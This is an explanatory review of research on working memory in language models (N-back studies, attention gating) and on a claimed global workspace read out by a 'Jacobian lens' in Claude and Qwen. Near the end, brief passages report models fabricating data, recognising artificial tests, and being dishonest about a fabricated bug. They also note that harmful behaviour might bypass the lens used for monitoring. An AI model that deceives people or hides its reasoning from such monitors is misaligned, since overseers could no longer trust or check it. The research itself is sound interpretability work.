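The temperature $\tau$ is normally 1. Suppose the target (the letter two back) scores 3, its two neighbours score 2.5 each and everything else is negligible. The target then gets only 45% of the attention, and each neighbour gets 27%. On the precision account, models mistake lures for matches because the head's scores for adjacent positions are too close, so it attends partly to the wrong letter. On the interference account, the head attends to the right letter, but information about other letters is mixed into the residual stream and corrupts the decision.

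*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested the two accounts against each other in 15 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. If precision is the problem, attention should be off target when a model makes an error, and sharpening it should help. If interference is the problem, attention should be on target even during errors, and removing the other letters' content should help more than sharpening attention.

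Each prompt contained three solved sequences and a test sequence of 24 letters, with the correct answers to earlier letters filled in. Gong measured performance by sensitivity, which compares the rate of correct "match" answers (hits) with the rate of wrong ones (false alarms):

$$d'=z(\text{hit rate})-z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here $z$ converts a rate into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A model that answers "match" equally often whether or not the letters match has a $d'$ of 0.

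| N | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 15 models | 2.57 | 1.93 | 1.40 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (largest) | 4.28 | 2.42 | 1.60 | 1.29 | 1.41 | 1.15 |

As in people, most errors occurred on lures. At N = 2, the median model answered "match" to 79% of lures one position away from the target, compared with 4% of other non-matching letters.

### Where attention lands when a model is wrong

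Gong used activation patching to find the attention heads that matter most for the task, then checked whether the top five attended at least as much to the target as to either neighbour. When models missed a match, these heads attended more to a neighbour than to the target only 16% of the time at N = 2, 7% at N = 3 and 8% at N = 4 (medians across models). In 41% to 57% of misses, the heads attended to the target but their output already pointed to the wrong answer. In another 27% to 43%, their output pointed to the right answer but later layers did not preserve it.

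The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, doesn't fit this pattern. Its attention was off target on 68% of misses at N = 2 and 51% at N = 3. Its top heads also matter less for the task, so they may not reveal much about how the model does it.

Lures produced the opposite result. On 91% to 96% of lure false alarms, a neighbouring position, usually the lure's, received more attention than the target. Gong explains that the heads attend to positions that match the current letter, and on these trials the lure holds that letter. To answer correctly, the model has to detect that the letter is at the wrong distance.

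A probe trained on the residual stream could tell matches from lures almost perfectly. At N = 2, it ranked a randomly drawn match above a randomly drawn lure nearly 100% of the time, while the model's own preference for "match" did so only 63% of the time. The probe also correctly identified 95% of the lures that the median model mistook for matches. The position of the repeated letter is available in the model's middle layers, but the model makes little use of it when answering.

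### Sharpening attention or removing the distractors

To test the two accounts causally, Gong lowered the temperature of the top three heads to 0.67, which in the example above would raise the target's share of attention from 45% to 51%. In a separate test, he weakened the letter identity of every earlier item except the target. The average activations for the 20 letters used in the task define a 19-dimensional subspace, and the intervention removes half of each distractor's component in it:

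$$h\mapsto h-\tfrac{1}{2}\,UU^{\top}(h-\mu)$$

| Intervention | Median change in $d'$ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the top three heads | +0.05 |
| Replace the top ten heads' outputs with averages | −0.93 |
| Replace ten random heads' outputs with averages | 0.00 |
| Remove half of the distractors' letter identity | +0.60 |
| Remove a random subspace of the same size | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's letter identity | −1.54 |

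Weakening the distractors helped in 42 of the 43 combinations of model and N. At N = 2 and 3, the median false-alarm rate fell from 23% to 9%, while the hit rate barely changed (81% to 83%). With these rates, $d'$ rises from about 1.6 to 2.3.

A simple model of the decision explains why the two interventions differ so much. Let $S$ be the difference that the target makes between matches and non-matches, $b$ the amount by which lures shrink it, and $\sigma_D$ and $\sigma_z$ the noise from distractors and from everything else. After removing a fraction $\alpha$ of the distractor content,

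$$d'=\frac{S-(1-\alpha)\,b}{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2\sigma_D^2+\sigma_z^2}}$$

With $S=3$ and the other three quantities equal to 1, $d'$ is 1.41 before the intervention and 2.24 after half the distractor content is removed. Sharpening one head can remove only the distractor content that head contributes, which is little if the head already attends mostly to the target. The formula predicts that complete removal works best, but in the experiment it raised $d'$ by only 0.46, less than half-strength removal did. Gong doesn't have an explanation for this.

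These interventions separate the two accounts less cleanly than Gong suggests. Sharpening a head that is attending to a lure sends even more attention to the lure, so we wouldn't expect it to help under either account. Erasing the lure's letter should help under both, because the head then has no repeated letter to find. Erasing it also requires knowing which item is the target, which is part of what the model has to work out. A more direct test would force the heads to attend to the target on lure trials. If the false alarms disappeared, misplaced attention would be the cause, and if they persisted, the lure's letter would have to be reaching the decision by another route.

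The evidence against the precision account is strongest for misses, where attention is usually on the correct position. For lures, the probe shows that the models contain the needed information, but it doesn't explain why they fail to use it.

### Why two layers are enough to find the item

Gong and Zhang proposed the precision account in 2024 for a transformer with a single attention layer and no residual stream. Such a network has an unusual handicap. Its output is a weighted average of what the letters contribute, and a fixed average can't test whether two letters are equal. Suppose K contributes $u_K$ to the decision and S contributes $u_S$, with weight $a$ on the current letter and $b$ on the target. Then

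$$(au_K+bu_K)+(au_S+bu_S)=(au_K+bu_S)+(au_S+bu_K)$$

The left side adds the outputs for the two matches (K with K, S with S), and the right side adds the outputs for the two non-matches. The totals are always equal, so no threshold can put both matches above both non-matches. The network can detect a match only by attending differently when the letters are the same.

Gong confirmed this in trained one-layer networks. When he fixed their attention on exactly the two relevant letters, $d'$ fell to about zero. Without this intervention, $d'$ declined as N rose, from 2.67 at N = 1 to 2.15 at N = 6. But how sharply the networks distinguished adjacent positions predicted neither their $d'$ nor their lure errors, so imprecise location doesn't seem to explain the decline even in these networks.

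In a two-layer network with a residual stream, a first-layer head can copy the letter from N positions earlier into the current position. The second layer then compares the two letters at that position. In networks with learned position codes, which mark where each letter is, $d'$ was between 6.4 and 7.2 at every N. Networks without position codes still failed because they couldn't pick out the right distance.

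The pretrained models have 6 to 48 layers, so their architecture doesn't impose this limit. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, had already reported that a two-layer transformer can learn such tasks perfectly while a diverse set of pretrained models can't do them. They also found that the models' errors favour recent items, that the representations of different items overlap, and that suppressing letter content improves performance. Their suppression method raised $d'$ by 0.11 when Gong repeated it, about a fifth of the gain from his own method.

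Larger models seem to spread the task over more heads. Ablating the top ten heads lowered $d'$ by about 1.6 in the smallest Pythia models but by only 0.21 in Qwen2.5-14B. Part of this trend may arise because ten heads are a much larger share of a small model. In the smallest Pythia model, ablating ten random heads lowered $d'$ by more than 1. The benefit of weakening distractors, however, grew with model size. At N = 3, weakening them raised Qwen2.5-14B's $d'$ from 1.60 to 3.38, above the unmodified model's score at N = 2.

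### Do the models understand the task?

A model that misunderstands the instructions will also do badly, however good its memory is. Gong, Wan and Wang (2024) concluded from N-back scores that GPT-3.5 can hold about three items, much like a person. Hu and Lewis (2024) questioned this in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* In their version, the model must name the letter from N steps earlier before judging whether the letters match, so its answer shows which letter it retrieved. The table gives the share of letters named correctly by three of their eight models.

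| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-14B | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

The Qwen model almost always named the letter one back, whatever N was. It did this 1-back task well, so its low score is not evidence of a small memory. A Gemma model in the middle group started with the right task but had drifted towards 1-back by halfway through the sequence. It made more 1-back errors when Hu and Lewis inserted 1-back answers into its earlier responses. The Llama model still named the right letter 57% of the time at 10-back, and 72% of the time after seeing solved examples of all the easier versions.

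This objection applies less to Gong's 2026 study. Gong filled in the correct earlier answers, so errors couldn't accumulate. The rule that best fitted a model's answers was the right one in 76 of 90 cases. The other 14 cases all involved small models at N = 4 or above.

The studies also test different steps. Once Hu and Lewis's models have written "k and r are", the letters are next to each other in the text and easy to compare. Gong's models have to retrieve and compare the letters without writing anything down, so a model could do well in the first study and badly in the second. Llama-3.1-70B is also five times the size of the largest model Gong tested.

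Language models don't show human-like limits in every memory task. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) reports that models had near-perfect memory in all ten human memory tasks it used, unless the researchers added a module that restricts what the model can store. *Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators* (2026) reports that all but the smallest models rarely accept false statements about what they have read, a mistake people make.

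But interference between old and new information seems to affect models of all sizes. *Unable to Forget* (2025) tested models with 0.6 billion to over 600 billion parameters and found that retrieval accuracy fell by roughly the same amount each time the volume of outdated information grew by a constant factor, with no sign of levelling off. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* suggests that these results can be reconciled if a context window removes limits on keeping information but not on manipulating it. Recalling a list needs little more than copying, while N-back requires the model to disregard items that were relevant a moment ago.

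### Can attention act as a gate?

Theories of human working memory describe an input gate, which determines whether and where to store an item, and an output gate, which determines which stored item to use. A transformer has no parts designed for gating, but Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, found that a small one can learn to do something similar.

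The task has two memory registers. In a simplified example, the network reads "store 4 in register A", "store 7 in register B" and "ignore 5 in register A". If it must then compare a 4 with register A, the correct answer is "same", because the 5 was never stored. The network had two layers of two attention heads each and no feed-forward blocks. The first layer combined each instruction with its register and symbol at one position, and the second layer looked up the relevant combination.

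In the network the researchers analysed, the keys acted as input gates. Positions with a "store" instruction received 86.8% of the second layer's attention on average, while those with an "ignore" instruction received 0.4%. When the researchers replaced only the keys of a stored item with those from an "ignore" version of the same input, attention moved away from that item in every test case. The queries acted as output gates. Changing the register in the query made the network look up the other register's item and compare the symbol with that item.

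Training doesn't always produce these gates. Of 20 further networks, five reached 100% accuracy, and most of those passed the tests for gating early in training. The other 15 were right 94% to 99.99% of the time, but many failed the gating tests, so they probably used less reliable strategies. Traylor and colleagues didn't test new symbols or more than two registers. Their result shows that attention can implement gates when a task rewards them, but a language model trained on ordinary text may not learn the same solution.

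Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, argues that a context window isn't really working memory, because it passively accumulates everything instead of actively maintaining selected items and protecting them from interference. He says that self-attention has no separate gate, because the weights that rank the items belong to the same operation that retrieves them. He therefore proposes adding a dedicated working-memory module to future systems.

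He is right about the design, but the paper has no experiments, and a network without a built-in gate may still learn to do what a gate does. Traylor and colleagues' network selects items by register and ignores others on instruction. Still, the ignored item remains in its context, and later layers could in principle read it. Gong's results suggest that this is a real weakness in pretrained models, since letters that should no longer matter still affect their answers. It is unclear whether a separate module would fix this, because a two-layer transformer trained on N-back doesn't have the problem.

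### Does one working memory serve many tasks?

These results don't show that working memory in language models is domain-general. Gong found similar results in 15 models, but all of them did the same task with letters. Xiong and colleagues report that models with better working memory also score higher on standard benchmarks, but a better-trained model would probably do better at both even if the two had nothing in common.

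Better evidence comes from tasks in which a model must remember which items belong together, such as which key is in which container. Gur-Arieh et al. (2026), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied ten such tasks in nine models and found that the models combine three retrieval mechanisms in a consistent pattern. A causal model that includes all three matched the language models' next-token distributions with 95% agreement. This suggests that models select items in the same general way across these tasks. However, a model can use the same kind of mechanism in different attention heads for different tasks, and these tasks are more alike than arithmetic and social reasoning are.

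Psychologists also test for a shared resource by giving people two tasks at once. If both tasks need the same limited resource, performance should suffer more than it would from distraction alone. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, Emura and Sugawara (2026) applied this idea to seven language models. They mixed sums into sentences word by word, as in "The 2 cocktail + blended 3 =", and then asked the models a question about the sentence.

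Some sentences were implausible, such as "The cocktail blended the bartender". People under mental load tend to understand such a sentence as its plausible counterpart, in which the bartender does the blending. Emura and Sugawara therefore measured the plausibility gap, which is accuracy on plausible sentences minus accuracy on implausible ones. They compared three conditions: the sentence alone, the sentence with sums that the model should ignore (noisy), and the sentence with sums that it had to solve (dual). The effect of the second task, beyond the clutter, is

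$$D=\text{gap}_{\text{dual}}-\text{gap}_{\text{noisy}}$$

In people, the gap was 2.5 percentage points for the sentence alone, 3.5 in the noisy condition and 6.4 in the dual condition, so $D$ is 2.9 points. With only 14 participants left after exclusions, the researchers didn't test whether this was significant.

The gap was also larger in the dual condition than in the noisy one for most sentence types in GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, although o3-mini and o4-mini stayed close to 100% accuracy throughout. The other four models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3) did worse on implausible sentences when the sums were simply present, and having to solve them generally made no clear difference. Without the noisy condition, all seven models would have appeared to show competition between the tasks.

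Even for the first three models, a shared memory is only one possible explanation. Solving the sums first may put more text between the sentence and the question, which could make the sentence harder to retrieve. Asking the model to copy out the sums without solving them would control for this. If the cause is a limited shared resource, the gap should also grow as the sums get harder, and tasks from other domains, such as reasoning about people's feelings, should be affected too.

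Researchers with access to a model's internals could test this more directly by finding the attention heads that carry out N-back, ablating them, and checking whether the model gets worse at sentence comprehension, arithmetic and remembering which key is where. Models could still recall words after Kean and Boix-Adsera removed their logic directions, so any store that the logic and recall tasks share probably lies along other directions, perhaps in the J-space, the sparse set of internal representations that a model is poised to put into words.

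## Do language models have a global workspace?

If logic, word recall and other tasks share a store, it has to hold information in a form that many parts of the model can use. Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, describes such a store in the brain. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel and mostly in isolation, and they share information through a small-capacity workspace that sends its contents to all of them.

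In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache summarise the neural version of the theory, which they developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux. In this version, the workspace is a network of neurons with long-range connections that amplifies one piece of information and keeps it active. Information enters it through what they call ignition, a sudden jump to sustained activity across much of the cortex about 250 milliseconds after a strong enough stimulus. A weaker stimulus produces a local response that soon fades.

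The theory began as an account of consciousness, but researchers can test its claims about the flow of information without deciding whether a system has experiences. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported a counterpart to the workspace in the company's Claude models, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. People can usually put the contents of their workspace into words, so the researchers looked for representations that a model is poised to put into words. They then tested whether these representations have the workspace's other properties.

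### The Jacobian lens

Suppose we add a small vector $\delta$ to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final residual stream at that position and at later ones. To a first approximation, the final stream at position $t'$ changes by

$$\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

This matrix of derivatives is a Jacobian. Multiplying the result by the model's output matrix $W_U$ gives the change in each token's score.

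In a single prompt, this effect mixes a general tendency to produce a word with whatever the model is doing at the time. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged the Jacobian over 1,000 prompts and over all pairs of a starting position and a later (or the same) position:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Suppose one direction raises the score of "rugby" by 5 in one prompt out of ten and has no effect in the other nine, while another direction raises it by 2 in all ten. The averages are 0.5 and 2, so the lens associates "rugby" much more strongly with the second direction.

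To read a residual stream $h_\ell$, the Jacobian lens replaces all later layers with this one matrix:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

The output is a ranking of every token in the vocabulary. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and applies $W_U$ directly, which works well in late layers but less well in earlier ones.

Each token has its own row in the matrix $W_U J_\ell$. This row is the token's J-lens vector, the direction that tends to make the model produce the token now or later. The J-space is the set of points that a few of these vectors can build:

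$$\sum_{i\in S}c_i v_i,\qquad c_i\ge 0,\quad |S|\le k$$

Here $v_i$ are J-lens vectors, $S$ is the chosen set of tokens and $k$ is usually at most 25. There are more tokens than dimensions in the stream, so without the limit on $k$, combinations could probably describe almost any activity. Because of this limit, the J-space is not a subspace like the one Kean and Boix-Adsera found for logic. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest point in the J-space, and it typically accounts for less than 10% of the variance.

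In the study's main experiment, the researchers measure how much of two J-lens vectors an activation contains, then swap the two amounts and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. If the amounts are 3.0 for "spider" and 0.2 for "ant", the swap subtracts 2.8 times the "spider" vector and adds 2.8 times the "ant" vector.

### Reporting a concept and holding it on request

In one test, the model was prompted to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked highly in the lens just before the model gave it as its answer. When "Soccer" was swapped for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's top five answers in 88% of trials.

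This is not surprising, because J-lens vectors are directions that promote words. A better test starts from a representation found without the lens. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the model's activity before it answered a prompt to "Tell me about" a concept, and subtracted the average activity for 100 other concepts. They split the result into a J-space part, which held about 6% to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. The table shows the effect of swapping each part. It also includes a similar test on questions that require an unstated intermediate step.

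| What the researchers swapped | New item in top five reports | New answer first on two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the separate representation | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant J-space contents held constant | 0% | 6% |

In the report test, the researchers rescaled every change to the same size. A part with 6.5% of the variance is about a quarter as long as the whole vector, so rescaling strengthens it roughly fourfold. The comparison shows that J-space directions are much more effective for their size, but it doesn't measure how much each part contributes at its natural strength.

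The 0% may also be weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers held the relevant J-lens coordinates constant in every layer. In the last layers, the J-lens vector for "Rugby" is nearly the same as the direction that makes "Rugby" the next word, so holding its coordinate constant there would block the answer however the model arrived at it. The two-step test largely avoids this problem, because the concept held constant (a country, say) is not the answer (its capital).

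Instructions also change the contents of the J-space. The researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting, and "orange" appeared in the readout partway through the word "crookedly". When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" in later layers. The copied text contained neither fruit nor arithmetic. Telling the model to ignore a concept made the concept appear less often than telling the model to think about it, but more often than giving no instruction.

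A concept can appear in the readout without explicit instructions. The model could correctly continue a passage that sets up an adjective without "adjective" appearing in the readout. When the question before the same passage asked for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" or a related token appeared at three positions.

### Intermediate steps and multiple uses

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. "Spider" appeared in the lens in the middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this with 50 two-step questions and randomly chosen replacements of the same type. The model's top answer fit the replacement in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

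Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had worked out the answer. If the "spider" vector simply contained some of the answer, 8, both swaps should work in the same layers. Intermediate results also come before the answer in longer calculations. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens in Opus 4.5 showed 21 first, then 42, then 49.

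The concepts can also be plans. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model planned to end the next line with "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". Replacing the concept "fight" with "light" at the start of that line also changed the word before the rhyme, so the line ended in "morning light".

Global workspace theory requires that many processes can use the same representation. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues applied the same swap, such as France for China, to questions about a country's capital, language and continent. In that example, all three answers changed to China's. The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category. The swap made the new answer the most likely one in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) at double strength.

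The shared representation controls the answer in about half of the trials. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. They mostly failed when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space, so the model may have been using another representation. For small numbers, it is unclear whether the model calculates outside the J-space or whether the vectors for number words match its concepts poorly.

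### Tasks that bypass the J-space

A shared store does not have to serve every task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages and asked questions that used the same information in different ways. They swapped the passage's language or the number of characters per line.

| Task | Relevant word in the lens? | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Yes | Spanish → French |
| Name a famous author in it | Yes | García Márquez → Victor Hugo |
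| Continue the passage | Yes | None, still fluent Spanish |
| Detect a switch to another language | Yes | None |
| Wrap the next line at the right length | No | None |
| Give the line's length | Yes | 46 → 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | Yes | F → S |

The results held across eight passages in the language test and eleven in the line-wrapping test. Both tests show that a model can use information without using its J-space version, but in different ways. In the language test, the researchers changed only the question tokens, so the model could still look up the Spanish words in the passage. In the line-wrapping test, number words did not appear in the lens, so a swap had almost nothing to change.

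To remove most of the J-space contents at once, the researchers zeroed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position over a band of layers. They spared any token among the intact model's ten most likely next tokens to avoid deleting the answer itself. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell nearly to zero.

Sonnet 4.5 fell well below the intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, at solving analogies, decoding a simple cipher, summarizing, answering trivia questions, translating and writing sonnets. Its performance hardly changed on five other tasks: answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, classifying sentiment and judging grammar.

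Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between flexible and automatic processing, but the division also matches the answer format. In the tasks where performance held up, the model chooses from given options or copies from the text, while in the tasks where performance fell, it has to produce the words itself. Trivia and the multiple-choice questions both test knowledge, yet performance fell only on trivia. The ablation may therefore partly disrupt the production of new content. Answer format can't fully explain the results, because performance on school mathematics problems held up much better when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. A good test would be to give the model the same two-step questions with and without answer options.

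Memory over a delay may also depend on the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache describe preliminary tests with sequences in which the first word determines the last, so that a sequence starting with "violin" always ends with "river". Ablating the J-space made it harder for the model to predict the last word when other words separated it from the first, but not when the two were adjacent. Distractors cause a similar difficulty in N-back, though nobody has reported using the lens on that task.

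### Where it operates and how much it holds

The lens gives mostly meaningless readouts in the first third of the model. Coherent concepts appear from about 38% of the way through the layers, and from about 92% the readout mostly shows the next word. Several measures change near these boundaries, including how sharply the readout favours a few words and how long a concept persists from one token to the next. All of these measures depend on the lens, and the early readouts may look meaningless because the lens works badly in those layers.

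A separate experiment gives some independent evidence for the lower boundary. Dehaene and Naccache had proposed testing for ignition with stimuli of graded strength, such as an image at varying contrast. The researchers ran a related test with ambiguous input, in which they replaced a country's input vector with a mixture of two countries:

$$(1-\alpha)\,e_B+\alpha\,e_A$$

In early layers, the activity changed gradually as $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1. From about layer 38 onwards, it stayed close to one country's pattern and then jumped to the other's. This happened in the full residual stream, so the result doesn't depend on the lens.

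A sharp jump could also occur without competition for a limited space. The training data contained no half-France, half-China tokens, and layers that have learned to recognise countries might push a mixture towards the nearest country. Researchers could test for competition by presenting two clear concepts and checking whether one keeps the other out.

Estimates of the J-space's capacity depend on what is counted. About 25 J-lens vectors are active above chance at a typical position in the workspace layers, but several may represent one idea, so the researchers tested the model with lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were in the top 25 of the readout in at least one workspace layer, and only one or two in any given layer. When the words came from one category, almost the whole category appeared in the readout after a few items, including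 words the model hadn't read yet. When the list switched from animals to colours, the animals disappeared from the readout within a few words.

The readout's limit of six unrelated words is close to human limits, but it isn't the model's memory span, because attention heads can still fetch a word that has left the readout. The limit on using several things at once is more relevant. The model could keep two concepts active at the same position, but had difficulty with multi-step arithmetic while holding another concept. Dehaene and Naccache call the loss moderate and consider it unclear whether the limits resemble those of the human workspace.

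### How the weights treat J-lens vectors

If the J-space is a shared format, many parts of the network should read from it. Gurnee and colleagues fed a J-lens vector $v$ into the next layer's feed-forward block and compared the size of the output with the typical size for random vectors $u$ of the same length:

$$\text{gain}(v)=\frac{\lVert \text{MLP}(v)\rVert}{\text{median}_u\,\lVert \text{MLP}(u)\rVert}$$

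The gain rose to about 10 in the workspace layers but stayed near 1 for the directions that individual neurons write. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that in some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components read from and write to J-space patterns as do so with ordinary patterns.

A small group of attention heads is also unusually strong and accurate at copying J-lens vectors between positions. The researchers ablated the top 1% of heads in the workspace layers by this measure. In the worst-affected layers, 67% of the top 25 words in the readout remained in the top 25, compared with 86% after ablating random heads from the same layers. The model's most likely next word changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

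The effect on a reporting task was much larger. The researchers inserted a J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", while the model read a question about whether it noticed an inserted thought. The intact model named the concept in 54% of trials, compared with 9% without these heads. The heads therefore help move a concept from one part of the text to the place where the model uses it.

### How much does the method build in?

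The lens selects directions by their effect on output words, so a link to verbal report is partly built in. The first-letter question is better evidence that the J-space does more than prepare words for output, because number words appear in the lens although the model never outputs the line's length. They appear at more positions than when the model is asked for the length directly.

Gurnee and colleagues used a training experiment to test the link between what a model is disposed to write and how it behaves. They interrupted records of Haiku 4.5 at work, asked for an ethical reflection and trained the model on suitable reflections. They then tested it without asking for a reflection. On a test of whether it would admit to a fabricated software bug, training lowered its dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07. Ablating 176 J-lens vectors for words about ethics and reflection raised the trained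 model's score to 0.22 but did not change the score of the model without this training, so the new behaviour depended largely on those representations. On a second test, of hidden deceptive instructions, the same kind of ablation reversed only part of the improvement.

The evidence from the weights depends more on the method. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of three invited responses published by Anthropic, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues point out that a lens based on effects should find influential directions. A direction can influence the output because later layers amplify it, so a high gain may partly reflect how the researchers chose the vectors. The researchers could check this by comparing J-lens vectors with directions that affect the output equally but aren't associated with a particular word.

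Another objection is that any good next-word predictor would develop something like this. The study partly supports it, since the J-space already exists before the training that turns the model into an assistant. In another response, Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internal workings of language models, explains why this might happen. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", the text could go on to mention his sport or his city, so the model looks up many facts in advance. It is efficient to represent "basketball" the same way for every possible use, including producing the word.

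If Nanda is right, the J-space could be real and important without being evidence that models and brains solved the same special problem. Gurnee and colleagues don't know when the J-space appears during training or how it changes with model size. Researchers could learn more by looking for it in untrained networks and in small models that predict text well but can't answer two-step questions.

The lens also has a fixed vocabulary. It has no single vector for "prompt injection", a hidden instruction planted in a model's input, so the concept appears as the separate words "prompt" and "injection". Qwen has single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases, and Nanda's team reports that one meaning "what does it mean" appeared in the lens on ambiguous sentences. An English-language model might represent the same idea without the lens being able to show it. A list of words such as "spider", "legs"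 and "eight" also doesn't show how the concepts are related.

### Separate processors and feedback

In Baars's theory, the workspace connects specialised processors. Gurnee and colleagues didn't look for such processors, and Butlin and colleagues note that "broadcast to every module" has no clear meaning in a system without modules. The partly separate neurons that Han and colleagues found for language and reasoning are possible candidates, but nobody has shown that they exchange information through the J-space. One could test this by swapping a concept in the J-space and measuring whether the neurons important to each domain respond to the new concept.

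The other major difference is feedback. Loops between brain regions keep the workspace active, whereas information in a standard transformer passes through each layer once per token. Dehaene and Naccache mention two features that might partly make up for this. Successive layers can serve as successive steps in a loop, and each word the model generates becomes part of its input. Looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, allow a closer comparison with the brain.

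Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark. In their view, the J-space matches a global workspace in its limited capacity, flexible use of information and separation from automatic processing. But they have reservations about ignition, and note that the J-space consists of directions spread over ordinary units, not dedicated ones. They helped develop global workspace theory, which the study supports, and several of the added tests came from their suggestions.

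Butlin and colleagues are more cautious. They find strong evidence for a privileged set of representations, which can be reported and used flexibly, and suggestive evidence for a unified stream with shared mechanisms for entry and use. They do not find enough evidence to establish a full global workspace.

### An independent test in Qwen

Nanda's team repeated parts of the study in Qwen 3.6 27B after Anthropic shared a draft. They built their lens from 25 prompts instead of 1,000, which should matter little because in Anthropic's tests, ten prompts worked almost as well.

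| Test | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|
| Swapping a concept before a report | Weak positive effect |
| Holding a concept on request | Moderate success |
| Separate bands of layers | Similar, but less distinct |
| Intermediate concepts in multilingual tasks | Reproduced |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate |
| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | Not reproduced |

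Nanda concludes that the core claims hold up, but his results are weakest on the two-step questions, rhymes and arithmetic, which provide much of the evidence that Claude uses the J-space for reasoning. He suggests that Qwen may be less capable, his team may have made errors, and their factual questions may have been too easy. If "France" and "Paris" have similar representations, for example, swapping the country may work only because it also changes the capital. The test is therefore stronger evidence that readable intermediate concepts exist outside Claude than that they play a role in reasoning. Anthropic has released its code, so other researchers can test more models.

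### A controller or a shared store?

Some contents of the J-space affect which operation the model performs. In one task, the model had to choose between A and B, repeating its last choice if the outcome had made it "happy" and switching if it had made it "sad". The lens showed words such as "repeat" or "switch" at the end of the prompt. Swapping these plans reversed the model's choices.

Another test required the model to suppress an obvious response. A passage about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower implies France without naming it, and the model had to name either the implied country or a different one. According to Dehaene and Naccache, ablating the implied concept's J-lens vector in the early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name the implied country. But when the task was to name a different country, the model wrongly gave the implied one about five times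 as often. They compare this to the role of the prefrontal cortex in suppressing automatic responses. A simpler explanation is that suppressing an answer requires information about which answer to avoid, and the J-space supplies that information to whatever does the suppressing.

A controller would also have to select what enters the J-space. The J-space's contents change with the question, so some mechanism selects them, but Gurnee and colleagues say they haven't identified it. The attention heads that copy J-lens vectors between positions could be part of this mechanism, or they could pass on what other parts have selected.

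The study therefore supports a shared store, or at least a shared format, that makes intermediate results and plans available to several operations, but it didn't find a controller. Such sharing is compatible with separate neurons for different domains, since different neurons can write to and read from the same directions.

Function-vector heads are a good place to look for the missing mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues note earlier findings that function vectors, which encode tasks, can be read as words and are carried by a few heads at similar depths. Researchers could check whether these are the same heads that copy J-lens vectors, then ablate them and read the J-space. If the heads select what enters the J-space, ablating them should make the lens show concepts that suit a different task. If they only transport information, the right concepts should still appear at first but fail to reach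 later positions.

### Reading reasoning that a model does not write down

The lens can also help people check a model's behaviour, because it sometimes shows assessments that never appear in the model's text. In Anthropic's tests, it showed signs that a model had recognised an artificial test or was fabricating data. Nanda expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting explanations than for confirming them, since it will miss some concepts and produce false alarms. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could become automatic enough to bypass the J-space, as line wrapping does.

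## Does the same organisation appear in other architectures?

Han and colleagues found that language is separated from reasoning in six models from four families, where a family is one developer's line of models, such as Llama or Qwen. The separation therefore doesn't depend on one company's data or training methods, but it may come from the models' shared architecture, the plan by which a network processes its input. All six are dense transformers, which run each layer once and use every neuron for every token, so the study doesn't show whether other architectures would develop the same separation.

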